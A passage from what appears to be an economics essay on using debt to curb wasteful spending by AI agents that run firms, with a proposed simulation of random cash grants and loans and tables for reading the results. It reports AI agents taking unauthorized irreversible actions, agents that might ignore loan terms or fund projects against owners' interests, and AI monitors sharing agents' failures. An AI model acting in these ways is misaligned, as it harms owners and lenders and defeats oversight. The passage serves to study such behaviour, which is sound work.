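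The corporate studies also assume that managers mostly obey the law, but Blycha and colleagues point to published incidents in which AI agents took unauthorized actions that nobody could undo. A lender to a firm run by such an agent couldn't count on the agent to respect the terms of a loan. Automatic payments would help only if people, not the agent, controlled the firm's accounts and borrowing.

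### A firm with few good projects

Some AI-run firms should fit Jensen's description of a mature business. An agent that runs the vending machines in one office building will soon have all the machines the building needs, and further investment there will earn little. Owners can create this condition by limiting what the agent may do, and can then treat everything the business earns beyond its running costs as surplus.

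The agent-run businesses so far, such as Andon Market, had no such surplus, so debt would only have hurt them.

A general-purpose agent may also have more good projects than a human-run firm of the same size. A vending company that wants to enter wholesaling usually has to hire people who know the trade, while an agent can assign another copy of itself to the work. In the worked example, if good projects returned 30% instead of 15%, debt stopped being worthwhile at about one bad year in four. An owner who underestimates what an agent could do with the money might therefore choose debt when it does harm.

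Economists could use Tobin's Q to judge a listed firm's investment opportunities, but a small AI-run firm has no share price. Its owners would depend on the agent's account of those opportunities, as shareholders depend on managers in Stulz's model. They can ask a different model to value the same projects, which is cheaper than hiring consultants. But Kolt cautions that AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor, so two models might agree because they make the same mistake.

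### A test with random cash grants

Researchers can give windfalls at random to AI managers in a simulation, so they would not have to worry, as Blanchard and colleagues did, that the money came with news about the firm's prospects.

The simulated firm could be the one in the worked example. It normally earns $100m a year, has $40m of good projects, and can put unlimited amounts into projects worth half of what they cost. The agent would have instructions to run the firm for its owners. Each year it would read a detailed enough description of every project to work out its value, and decide how much cash to invest, keep or pay out.

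A random half of the runs would receive a $60m grant in the third year. Independently of the grant, a random half would start with a $500m loan, its proceeds already paid out to the owners, and owe $50m a year in interest. In some years earnings would be $45m, so that the test would cover the drawbacks of debt as well as its benefits.

Researchers would record payouts, spending on good and bad projects, and the total value that owners and lenders received. Unlike EnterpriseArena's score, this measure would not reward an agent for raising money and leaving it in the bank.

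An agent that put every spare dollar into bad projects would waste these amounts in a normal third year:

| | No grant | $60m grant |
|---|---|---|
| No debt | $60m | $120m |
| $50m of interest a year | $10m | $70m |

Debt cuts the waste by $50m, but the grant adds $60m of waste whether or not the firm has debt, because the interest was fixed before the money arrived. Ordinary debt takes away the cash that lenders expected the firm to have, but leaves an unexpected windfall with the manager.

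This lets researchers separate debt's two effects, taking cash away and threatening default. Taking cash away lowers waste by the same amount in both columns. If the grant adds much less than $60m of waste at firms with debt, the threat of default is probably influencing the agent, which may be saving part of the grant to pay interest in a bad year. Another group of runs could have a loan that sends all cash above a set level to the lender. Waste with a grant should then fall from $70m to about $10m, even if the agent ignores the risk of default.

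To distinguish bad aims from lack of skill, researchers could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, to value each project. The results would then have these readings:

| What the agent does | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Pays out its spare cash without having any debt | The model shows no free cash flow problem in this setting, and debt would only add the risk of default |
| Funds projects that it has itself valued below their cost | Its aims differ from the owners', which is the agency cost Jensen described |
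| Funds bad projects that it has valued above their cost | It lacks skill; debt would limit the loss, and so would a better model |
| Keeps the grant in the bank | It is saving for bad years or avoiding decisions; if it also does so in runs without bad years, saving is the less likely reason |
| Drops bad projects and keeps good ones when it has debt | Debt works as Jensen predicted |
| Drops good and bad projects alike when it has debt | Debt limits spending without improving it, as the Census data on factories suggested |
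| Spends as before and defaults | It gives default too little weight or doesn't see it coming, so only payments outside its control would limit it |

Su's rules for measuring how agents respond to incentives would help here. Su recommends assigning changes at random among similar tasks, holding everything else fixed, running each trial long enough for delayed effects to appear, and reporting the margin of error.

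Researchers would also need many runs. Suppose waste per dollar of grant varies between runs with a standard deviation of 50 cents, and researchers want to detect a difference of 20 cents between firms with and without debt. They would need about 200 runs for each of the four combinations of grant and debt, or 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Eight hundred runs of one model are more like 800 decisions by one manager than one decision by each of 800 managers. Researchers would have to repeat the test with models from several developers, and again when new versions came out. They should also reword the instructions, since an agent told to "grow the business" might waste money only because its owner seemed to ask for it.

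A model may also treat simulated money differently from real money. A trial with real vending machines could check this at modest cost. If 100 machines each had an AI manager and a random half received $1,000 each, the grants would total $50,000, half of what Andon Labs gave the agent that ran Andon Market. If agents returned the money in the simulation but spent it on unwanted stock in real offices, that would be strong evidence against using simulations to decide how much cash an AI manager should control.
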